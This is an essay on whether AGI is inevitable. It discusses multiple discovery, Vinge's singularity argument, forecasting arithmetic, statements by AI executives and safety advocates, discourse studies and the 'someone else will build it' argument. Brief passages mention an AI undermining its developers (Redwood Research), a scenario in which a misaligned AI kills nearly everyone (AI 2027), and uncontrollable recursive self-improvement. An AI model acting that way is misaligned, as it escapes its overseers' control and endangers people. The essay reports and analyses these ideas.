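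By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases of multiple discovery. He also observed that several scholars had independently noticed the phenomenon, making it a multiple discovery itself, according to (Roughly) Daily. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he explained that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Merton thought social needs could draw researchers' attention to a problem, so presumably a ban or a loss of funding could draw it away.

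The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that lists like these only show that multiple discovery is possible. To know how common it is, we also need to count the discoveries that only one person made. He collects several attempts to do this:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy infers that the chance over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.
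- In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure before they publish it, independent teams were working on the same or closely related structures in 2.9 percent of cases.
- Even if every dispute over who invented something first was a true case of simultaneous invention, such cases made up only about 0.02 percent of successful American patent applications.

Clancy then asks how long an idea would stay undiscovered if the person working on it gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of finding it each year, the chance that nobody finds it within twenty years is 54 to 67 percent. So most papers probably contain ideas that nobody else would have found in that time.

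Important ideas are less likely to go unfound, because people can often see in advance that they are important. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy assumes, rather than measures, a 10 percent chance each year that someone finds an important idea. At that rate, the chance that it goes unfound for twenty years is only 12 percent. He compares knowledge to a tree with a sturdy trunk, whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere.

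AGI belongs with the trunk, since people have known for decades that it would matter enormously and thousands of researchers are working toward it. If any one of the people who developed today's methods had chosen another career, somebody else would probably have developed something similar. This is good evidence for individual powerlessness, at least for inventors.

Simultaneous invention is very weak evidence that people are collectively powerless to stop a technology. Ogburn and Thomas could only list inventions that somebody had made, so an invention that everybody had decided against couldn't appear on their list, however many people might have been able to make it. Nobody was trying to stop Alexander Graham Bell or Elisha Gray from inventing the telephone, so their race to the patent office doesn't show whether a determined government could have stopped either of them.

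Kelly believes that the general course of technology is inevitable, but accepts that this is hard to prove. In *Progression of the Inevitable* he says that convincing proof would require running history more than once and getting the same result each time. The Cold War partly cut Soviet mathematicians off from American ones for decades, which came a little closer to such a rerun than most events do. Clancy describes how, around 1990, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he asked in America could solve. The two communities had developed different areas of mathematics. But it isn't clear how many of the most important results only one side had, and those are the results that matter for a comparison with AGI.

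### Whether anyone could halt it

The claim that people are collectively powerless is harder to defend than the claim that they are individually powerless, and its best-known defense is only a few sentences long. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because the competitive advantage is so great that a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

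This is a strong argument against one country passing a law alone. But Vinge was writing about all the governments of the world. If they all enforced the same law, the "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a group that hid from its government. Whether that is realistic depends on how much equipment AGI requires and how easily inspectors could find it. Vinge reports estimates of the computing power required, but he doesn't address inspection in his argument against such laws.

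Vinge makes a better argument elsewhere in the paper, where he lists several routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become intelligent, large networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. A ban on one route would leave the others open, and some of them, such as better links between people and computers, would look harmless for a long time. But the more routes he includes, the less we can infer from his prediction about AGI in particular.

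Vinge was also less of a fatalist than the famous sentence suggests. He called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. In Cohen's terms, it will happen because of what people do. "We are the initiators," Vinge wrote. He compared the situation to an avalanche, which small things can trigger and people may be able to nudge in a less harmful direction.

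Vinge also thought the singularity might not happen at all. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s. He returned to this possibility in a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has a few years left. The mathematician I. J. Good, whose idea of an intelligence explosion Vinge was using, thought in the 1960s that it would probably come before the end of the twentieth century.

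In a post on Noahpinion, Noah Smith relies on Vinge's argument. He thinks frightened people could at most slow AGI down, and adds that this would only change the date.

Suppose that, at today's pace, AI is *T* years from the level at which an intelligence explosion begins. If people slow progress to a fraction *s* of today's pace, the wait becomes *T*/*s* years. If *T* is five years, counted from 2027, halving the pace moves the start of the explosion from 2032 to 2037, which is Smith's delay.

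At a tenth of the pace, however, the explosion would come after fifty years, in 2077. Some of the options between halving the pace and stopping completely would postpone it beyond the lifetimes of most people now working on AI. Smith could reply that governments too divided to stop AI would also be too divided to cut its pace by nine tenths. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about politics, and the arithmetic doesn't support it. His figures also leave out what people might do with the extra time, such as using five more years to negotiate the halt he thinks impossible.

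Smith thinks that even steady progress, without an intelligence explosion, will make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom he cites on the other side, find that each unit of AI progress is costing more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, superhuman AI could arrive later than he expects without anyone deciding to slow down.

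### "Eventually" and "this decade"

Two people can agree that AGI is nearly certain to arrive and disagree about whether to prepare for it now. Suppose each year, if AGI hasn't yet arrived, there is a fixed chance *p* that it will. The chance that it arrives within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance each year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |
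| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |

If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it doesn't arrive within ten years is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so it has about an 89 percent chance of arriving in that time. At 5 percent a year, the chance is about 40 percent. Someone who believed either estimate would be right to say that AGI will almost certainly come eventually, but the difference matters a great deal to a student deciding whether to begin ten years of medical training.

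"Eventually" isn't guaranteed either, because the yearly chance may not stay fixed. Suppose it starts at 20 percent and halves every year, perhaps because governments tighten their restrictions or the research gets harder. The chance that AGI ever arrives is then only about 35 percent, even over all of future time. AGI is certain to arrive eventually only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly.

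The yearly chance of AGI depends on what many people are likely to do. Physicists can treat the yearly chance that a radioactive atom decays as fixed, because people's decisions don't normally affect it. But a forecaster who puts the yearly chance of AGI at 20 percent has already made assumptions about how much companies will spend and what governments will allow.

### Rival views of history

Forecasters can't measure the yearly chance of AGI directly, so they have to rely partly on their ideas about how technology develops. Fisher and Severini divide the people who argue about AI's future into transformationalists, who think AI will transform society, and skeptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge think the transformation is certain, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it is likely. Weak skeptics make their own long-term predictions and get different answers, while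 strong skeptics think such predictions are worthless or a distraction.

People were making such predictions long before computers. Henry Adams, an American historian, noticed how quickly coal production was doubling and generalized this into a law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The modern version of the dispute is between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then leveling off, but he thinks a new technology always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis thinks progress as a whole follows an S-curve too, and that we may be somewhere in the middle of it. Kurzweil says they disagree only about when it will level off. Their disagreement is hard to settle because an S-curve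 looks much like exponential growth in its early stages.

Neither method has a good record. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at about 72 percent, though he said his prediction was only notional. The share in the United States had reached about 92 percent and was still rising when Fisher and Severini wrote.

Asking experts doesn't remove the problem. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys to conclude that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini found that only 31 percent of the people approached in the more recent survey replied, and that about 68 percent of those who took part came from conferences the pollsters had organised. People who attend AGI conferences probably expect AGI, so the surveys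 may have repeated the views Bostrom was trying to avoid.

Fisher and Severini say that the dispute comes down to three questions that science can't answer: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall. They are too pessimistic about the first. They wrote in January 2025, when skeptics could still argue that a system trained on human work would never do better than humans. Since then, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward, in 88 hours, according to Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes. That evidence ought to change people's minds, though it doesn't settle what intelligence is.

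Their argument about the burden of proof is stronger. In their view, anyone who says that AGI is on the horizon has to argue that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that history will keep following its long-term pattern and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Anyone who says that AGI is certain has to be certain of all three. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all three were true would be only 51 percent. The probability of AGI itself could be different, because AGI might still arrive by a slower route if one of the three were false.

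## Who says AGI is inevitable

Hardly anyone who builds or funds AI says outright that AGI will come regardless of what people do. More often they say that it is close, or that no single company or country could hold it back, and use a metaphor to suggest the stronger claim. Several of them changed their position during 2026, so the dates of their statements matter.

People who say AGI is inevitable don't all predict the same thing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes about both AGI and superintelligence. Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The executives who spoke in November 2026 talked about superintelligence. These differences mostly affect how soon each of them expects the technology to arrive.

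### OpenAI

Altman made the claim most plainly in a private email to Elon Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He offered this as a reason to start a new project, since if AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

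His public writing is less direct. In July 2024 he told readers of *The Washington Post* that they faced a choice between a future in which America and its allies led AI and one in which authoritarian governments did. He said there was no third option, which ruled out a future in which nobody builds it.

Two months later, in *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away, that it could take longer, and that he was confident of getting there. Three thousand days from then would be the end of 2032. He placed the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, as if it were the next in a series, and wrote that the path to it "is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Read literally, this makes the Intelligence Age inevitable only if people supply all three, which they can decline to do.

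In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was already "past the event horizon". Nothing can return from inside a black hole's event horizon, so the image implies that nobody can now turn back. His reason was that the hardest scientific insights had already been found. That is evidence that AGI is feasible, and perhaps near, but it has no bearing on what governments could do.

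OpenAI's position has since changed. In September 2026 Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. A cap is worth proposing only if the companies could keep to it or a government could make them. Pachocki's proposal is therefore hard to reconcile with the 2015 email, though it is fairly consistent with the essays.

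### Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known statement on the subject is conditional. In January 2026 the company published what it calls a constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. The document also explains why a company that considers AI so dangerous is building it. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less. Anthropic doesn't assert there that powerful AI is coming regardless, but the argument justifies the company's existence only if it is, so it is fair to treat the condition as something Anthropic believes.

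In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the claim without the "if". *The Adolescence of Technology* starts from a film scene in which a scientist says the one question she would ask aliens is how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. Amodei believes that humanity is now entering the same stage, "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". The metaphor makes the change seem inevitable, since children become adolescents without anyone deciding that they should. He also writes that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", but someone has to hand it over, and his company is one of the few that could.

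Toward the end of the essay, Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. He says that if one company refuses to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way of persuading them not to. He therefore considers it untenable to stop the technology or even to slow it substantially.

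The remark about the transistor comes close to fatalism, though "probably" softens it. In the rest, Amodei argues group by group that people are powerless to stop AI. The only group he thinks could stop it is a coalition that includes the authoritarian governments, and he claims nobody could assemble one, which is a judgement about diplomacy. Even in January he made one exception. He thought democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips and use the few years this gained them to build more carefully.

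Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads Amodei as affirming "his commitment to racing" and stating flatly that others will go ahead regardless. He also quotes a passage in which Amodei criticises "doomerism", including the belief that doom is inevitable, "which is both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Mowshowitz objects that the label caricatures people who are more worried than Amodei is. The belief that powerful AI is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling, and the head of an AI laboratory can do much more than a pessimist to make his own prediction come true.

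Eight months later Amodei asked the industry to do part of what he had called untenable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and he proposed three responses. The news agency ANI listed them in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026): outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies over the pace of progress, and cooperation among countries. Anthropic committed itself to the first on its own. The other two need partners, and in January he had thought it impossible to recruit them. This was a real change of position on how fast to develop AI, though not necessarily on whether AGI will arrive.

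Industry employees gave an open letter almost the same title, *Pacing the Frontier*. Anyone who asks for pacing must believe that someone can set the pace, so to that extent the request is incompatible with fatalism.

### Investors, Nvidia and the White House

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in OpenAI, sounds more certain than any of the laboratory heads, but he is certain that technology is good, not that it is inevitable. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he lists among his enemies the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back from a new technology that might cause serious harm. He wrote that it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire" (quoted in Pérez-Urbina, 2025, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*). He writes as though his opponents might win, and if a principle could have prevented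 that progress, then it was not inevitable.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, note that he rejects technological determinism in theory, but they still call him a determinist because he treats free markets and new technology as the only route to prosperity and dismisses every alternative. But a person can believe that there is only one route to prosperity without believing that anyone is bound to take it.

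The effective accelerationists (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, are the clearest fatalists. In their early statement of principles, they wrote that readers couldn't stop the acceleration and might as well embrace it. Pérez-Urbina says the movement has turned faith in technology into a moral duty to speed it up at all costs. This duty conflicts with their fatalism, because an acceleration that nobody can stop doesn't need supporters. Accelerationists could borrow Chrysippus's answer and say that the acceleration happens through people like them, but then people who behaved differently could slow it.

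Jensen Huang has been more careful than either. In March 2024 he told an audience at Stanford University that AI would reach AGI within five years if the term meant passing the tests that people take. He said it might be much further off under other definitions, because scientists still don't agree on how human minds work. This is a claim about how soon AGI will arrive, under a stated definition. He opposed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, but that was a view about what the industry should do, and a person can oppose a slowdown without thinking it impossible.

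Donald Trump's remarks that month were of the same kind. Business Today reported that he rejected a slowdown because America was ahead of China, he wanted "to keep it that way", and "whoever wins AI, wins". By the end of September he was promising never to hold the technology back, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). In promising this, he assumed that he could hold it back. Trump thinks slowing down would be a mistake, but nothing in these remarks commits him to thinking it impossible.

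Government documents can describe AI in more fatalistic terms than the politicians who sign them do. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany. The study found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, then used the uncertainty about its future to argue for state leadership.

### Wang's post and the replies to it

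Meta takes the arrival of superintelligence for granted in *The Future is for Everyone*. The company says that people will be able to use it "in the next few years", and that the defining questions of the age are "who will have access to superintelligence and what will we direct it towards". It doesn't include whether to build superintelligence among those questions. Alexandr Wang works for Meta, which made his post of 22 November 2026 more surprising than it would have been from an outsider.

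Wang says that superintelligence is arriving and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences. He bases his confidence on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he calls the pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment. He grew up in Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb, and he thinks many physicists would call the bomb "a homework problem" compared with the proof. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* quotes him as saying the proof came from an "alien mind that we don't understand".

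Wang then cites a precedent. In December 2024 an OpenAI model called o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. Wang argues that those problems already demanded more raw intelligence than engineers and businesspeople need in their daily work. The models still lacked specialist knowledge and context and faced practical obstacles, but two years of work removed many of these limits. Coding was now "nearly solved", he wrote, and the models had become useful general assistants with powerful cybersecurity abilities.

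He expects the Riemann proof to affect science as the school contest affected office work. He considers AI research much less demanding than proving the hypothesis, so he expects models to be able to automate it and improve themselves. He also expects them to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his warning that nearly every field could move "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor".

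This argument treats difficulty as a single scale, on which anything that can do the hardest task can do all the easier ones. The atomic bomb is a poor example of this, because its designers had the basic physics early and most of the Manhattan Project's money went on enormous plants to make uranium and plutonium. Wang expects researchers to overcome the remaining practical obstacles as they did the earlier ones, but his only precedent comes mostly from software, where experiments are cheap.

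After making the forecast, Wang says he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a system 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field. He asks for progress on safety, alignment and security, and for more thought about how to proceed. He then makes his complaint about lazy thinking and adds that "there is much more at stake". He argues that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI and should build technology that gives everyone more agency. He strongly believes this is possible, though probably only if the whole industry departs from its "default path".

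It is unclear whether Wang denies that superintelligence is inevitable. The lazy belief has two parts, that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the one problem left, and his reply that more is at stake may reject only the second. His follow-up the next day doesn't settle the matter, because the "path" he called "not inevitable" could be the route to superintelligence or the route from there to a handover. If he rejects only the second part, he agrees with his colleagues that superintelligence is coming and disagrees about what has to follow. His opening sentence supports this reading, but his talk of the whole industry changing course suggests that he rejects the first part too.

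Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the post but pointed out that Wang never says Meta will slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian's alternative, quoted in Common Dreams, is to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. In the follow-up, Wang said Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months and had taken a leading part in the "SI Accords", a set of commitments that its rivals had also signed. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted every laboratory to devote the "vast majority" of its computing power to customers and not to recursive self-improvement. That would still leave a minority for self-improvement, and the laboratories have so much computing power that even a small share could support a lot of it.

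Musk replied to the excitement, also on 22 November, with "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". Proving one theorem, with a mathematician choosing the approach, falls well short of outperforming the best humans in nearly every field, so it does not settle the question of inevitability as superintelligence would. Musk has also changed sides more than once. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in the same year he founded a laboratory to train them. In September 2026, according to ANI, he responded to Amodei's call for pacing by posting "Dario is right".

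### Safety advocates who plan for arrival

Safety advocates disagree more openly than the executives do about whether AGI is inevitable. Some treat AGI as likely and ask how to survive it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety research at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, mainly because he expected the trends in computing power and efficiency to continue. "The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first," he wrote in the series' *Parting Thoughts*, so America "can't simply 'pause'" and must quickly expand its power supply to build data centres at home. By "can't" he means "mustn't", since he evidently thinks that America could pause but that doing so would be a disaster if China didn't pause too. In the terms used for the other speakers, he believes in imminence and in individual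 powerlessness, where the individual is a country.

Others prepare for a race because they think one might happen, without saying that it has to. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if the systems are trying to undermine their developers. In October 2025 he set out plans for different levels of political will. In the most favourable case, governments reach a strong international agreement and slow development for years. In one of the least favourable, a few worried employees do what they can inside a company whose leaders don't take the danger seriously.

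Forecasts cause more confusion. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American laboratory month by month until its researchers find signs that their AI is misaligned. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee presses on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and people survive. Readers who remember the scenario as a countdown overlook the committee's decision, but they are partly right, because superintelligence arrives in both endings and the decision affects only what kind it is.

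In July 2026 the same group published *Plan A*. "Plan A isn't another prediction," wrote Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). "It's a wish list". The scenario describes what the group fears will happen if things go on as they are, while *Plan A* describes what it would like people to do instead. Readers who take the scenario as the group's whole view will think the group more fatalistic than it is.

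Critics can also leave out a forecast's stated conditions when they summarise it. Jedlička discusses a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves until they reach a singularity. Ishizaki and Sugiyama say that the model "operates under the assumption of no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička calls this assumption highly unlikely to hold, and he is right that it makes the model a poor guide to the future. But modelling what would happen if nobody interfered is different from predicting that nobody will. His criticism is stronger against Krook, another of his examples, because Krook does predict that people will never challenge the AI systems during a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy.

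### Safety advocates who deny it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a conditional claim in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that governments should therefore agree to ban it.

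Yudkowsky hasn't always sounded as if he thought trying to stop AGI was worthwhile. In a post published on April Fools' Day 2022, only partly as a joke, he said that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and that the remaining goal was to die with dignity. A year later, in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He was no less pessimistic about the technical problem, but he now wanted governments to avoid it by preventing AGI from being built.

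PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, explicitly denies that AGI is inevitable. It says AGI depends on very highly paid engineers, an unrestricted supply of specialised chips and the public's willingness to let companies gamble with its future. People could withdraw any of these, so AGI is at most conditionally inevitable, and PauseAI's campaign targets those conditions.

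The 2023 letter that Musk signed, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked for a six-month pause. The institute's October 2025 statement goes further, asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it. The statement concerns superintelligence, so a person could support it and still want someone to build AGI.

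By late 2026 this position had supporters in Congress. In September Bernie Sanders and Texas congressman Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. After Wang's post, Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said that action "can't wait until 2027". She and Aschenbrenner both believe AI is advancing very fast, but he concludes that America must build faster, while she wants Congress to act quickly to stop it.

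### How researchers have read these texts

Selective quotation can easily make a group sound fatalistic or reasonable. Three discourse studies have been more systematic, though with small samples. Discourse analysis is the close study of how wording frames a subject and whose interests the framing serves.

Oldenburg and Papyshev made a qualitative comparison of three texts, each representing a different camp: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for people worried about extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of AI's present harms. They asked the same questions of each text, including whether it presents AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency. They chose the texts because the organisations are prominent and the documents read like manifestos, which probably selects for confident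 writing.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps are deterministic, since each expects a particular future unless people intervene as the camp recommends. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", while acknowledging that MIRI sees a narrow window for governments to act and wants them to build an "off switch". MIRI's prediction is therefore conditional, and no more fatalistic than a doctor's warning that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics. The label "deterministic" fits DAIR even less well, because its researchers insist that people may refuse to build a technology at all. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe the physicist Max Tegmark as treating AGI as an unavoidable milestone, but he is president of the Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Their better point is that a writer who allows only one remedy, and very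 little time for it, can leave readers feeling that nothing else is worth considering.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He chose them because they belong to the same genre and appeared within weeks of each other, although their writers run rival companies with different attitudes to risk. He found that both writers deny being prophets but then prophesy, present AGI as the next stage of history, admit risks without letting them change the conclusion, and make their own companies seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests. Barkett thinks the similarity comes partly from the position the two companies share, because rivals have reasons to sound different. He allows that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed.

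Barkett's reading of Altman is persuasive in places. Altman compresses decades of disputed research and investment into the words "deep learning worked", which leaves out everyone who made it work. The evidence on Amodei is thinner. Barkett's main quotation for inevitability is a passage saying that simple moral intuitions lead to democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". That passage is about political values, and it contains a denial of inevitability. *The Adolescence of Technology* would have given him much better material. He also counts Amodei's caveats as part of the technique because, he argues, they don't narrow what follows. Yet Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and Barkett himself calls the list a real analytical effort. He uses two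 texts and no counts, and it is hard to see what a laboratory head could write that would be evidence against his theory.

Pérez-Urbina used the largest sample and the most explicit rules. He began with 19 people who control how companies build or fund AI, found 32 texts of at least 750 words that they had published since 2017, and kept two texts each from the seven people who had written most on the subject. He labelled individual sentences with 12 codes for faith in technology, the opposites of those codes, and 10 codes for responses to worries about AI.

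He calculated two scores from the codes. *P* is the weighted number of labels per 1,000 words for excessive faith in technology, or for reinforcing that faith when answering worries. *N* is the same count for labels that go the other way. A text's adherence is *P* − *N*. Its balance is the smaller of the two divided by *P* + *N*, and runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. In his worked example, *P* is 10 and *N* is 5, so adherence is 5 and balance is one third.

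On average, the 14 texts leaned moderately toward faith in technology, but they varied widely. Andreessen's two leaned extremely far that way, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. In 13 of the texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified, managed or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. Andreessen's manifesto, the exception, acknowledges no risks.

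Ten of the 14 texts combine a utopian future with technology as the driver of progress, but they can't be counted as 10 claims of inevitability, let alone claims that AGI is inevitable. The code for technology as the driver covers any sentence that treats technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable engine" of progress, so an author who called vaccines essential to public health might receive the same label as one who said that nobody could stop AI.

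Pérez-Urbina also reports that five of the seven authors scored higher on adherence in their later text than in their earlier one. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would rise about 23 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a trend. He warns that the differences may reflect the audience or the occasion. His rules also exclude short posts and speeches that weren't published as articles. This leaves out Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and would have left out Wang's follow-up.

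Barkett and Pérez-Urbina classify Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* differently. Barkett says it makes AGI look historically inevitable. Pérez-Urbina uses it as one of his two examples of "benign techno-optimism", a kind of writing that tempers its hopes by, among other things, denying that technology inevitably drives progress. They disagree less than this suggests, because Barkett is asking whether Amodei treats AI's arrival as settled, while Pérez-Urbina is asking whether he treats its benefits as settled. Amodei can assume that powerful AI will come and still argue that people have to work for a good result, much as Wang does on the weaker reading of his post.

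## The argument that someone else will build it

Sam Altman's 2015 email and Dario Amodei's January essay both rely on the argument that if we don't build it, someone else will. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes the newsletter Obsolete, says people in the labs usually add that the someone else would be less responsible. This is a weaker claim than fatalism, since it holds only that AGI will come whatever the speaker does, and the speaker uses it to justify taking part.

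Scientists argued this way long before anyone was trying to build AGI. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner quotes three scientists from the 1940s and 1950s, and they don't all make the same point.

### Heisenberg, Wiener and Oppenheimer

In August 1945, a group of German nuclear scientists held by the Allies in England heard that an American atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. One of them, Otto Hahn, had discovered uranium fission, the splitting of the atom that makes the bomb possible. He took the news so badly that the others feared he would harm himself. The physicist Werner Heisenberg later reconstructed their conversation from memory, and in his account he told the others that "guilt" was the wrong word because any individual discoverer is replaceable. He argued that if Einstein had not found relativity, somebody else would have, perhaps Poincaré or Lorentz, and that Fermi or Joliot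 might have found fission a few years later without Hahn. He concluded that Hahn bore no more responsibility than anyone else who might have made the discovery.

Heisenberg was probably right that somebody would have found fission, but a few years could have mattered a great deal. Less than seven years passed between Hahn's discovery and Hiroshima. If somebody else had made the discovery in 1942 and the rest had taken as long, the first bomb would have been ready in about 1949, well after the war. Heisenberg had also worked on Germany's uranium project, so he had a personal reason to find the argument attractive.

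In 1947 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote about work he was still doing. He thought that he and his colleagues couldn't suppress the new techniques, which "belong to the age", and that trying to would only leave the subject to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Heisenberg had assumed that Hahn's replacements would have been as good as Hahn, but Wiener expected his own to be worse than he was. This made the argument a reason to continue the work rather than an excuse for work already done.

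Wiener believed that he was replaceable, but he still refused some of the work. In the same book he advised his colleagues to explain the dangers to the public and to keep to subjects far from war, such as physiology. That year *The Atlantic* published his letter refusing to send one of his wartime papers to a researcher at an aircraft company, because it might help to make guided missiles.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, explained in 1954 why his feelings about developing the hydrogen bomb had changed. He said the 1949 plan was "a tortured thing" that people could reasonably argue against, but the 1951 plan was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He wanted the bomb built because he could see how to build it, and he didn't mention the Soviet Union in this answer, although a Soviet atomic test had prompted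 the American programme.

In 2019 Altman told *The New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible", a deliberate paraphrase of Oppenheimer, according to Obsolete. People who find a problem irresistible have a motive to believe that somebody will solve it anyway. That motive is a reason to check the belief carefully, though it doesn't make the belief false.

### The modern argument

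Spelled out, the argument that people now make about AGI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build AGI.
2. If I abstain, it will arrive at almost the same time.
3. If I take part, the result will be safer.
4. No enforceable agreement to stop is available.
5. So I should build it.

The "I" can be an engineer, a company or a country.

The best evidence that someone will build AGI is how many people are trying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of whose leaders dismissed safety concerns. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

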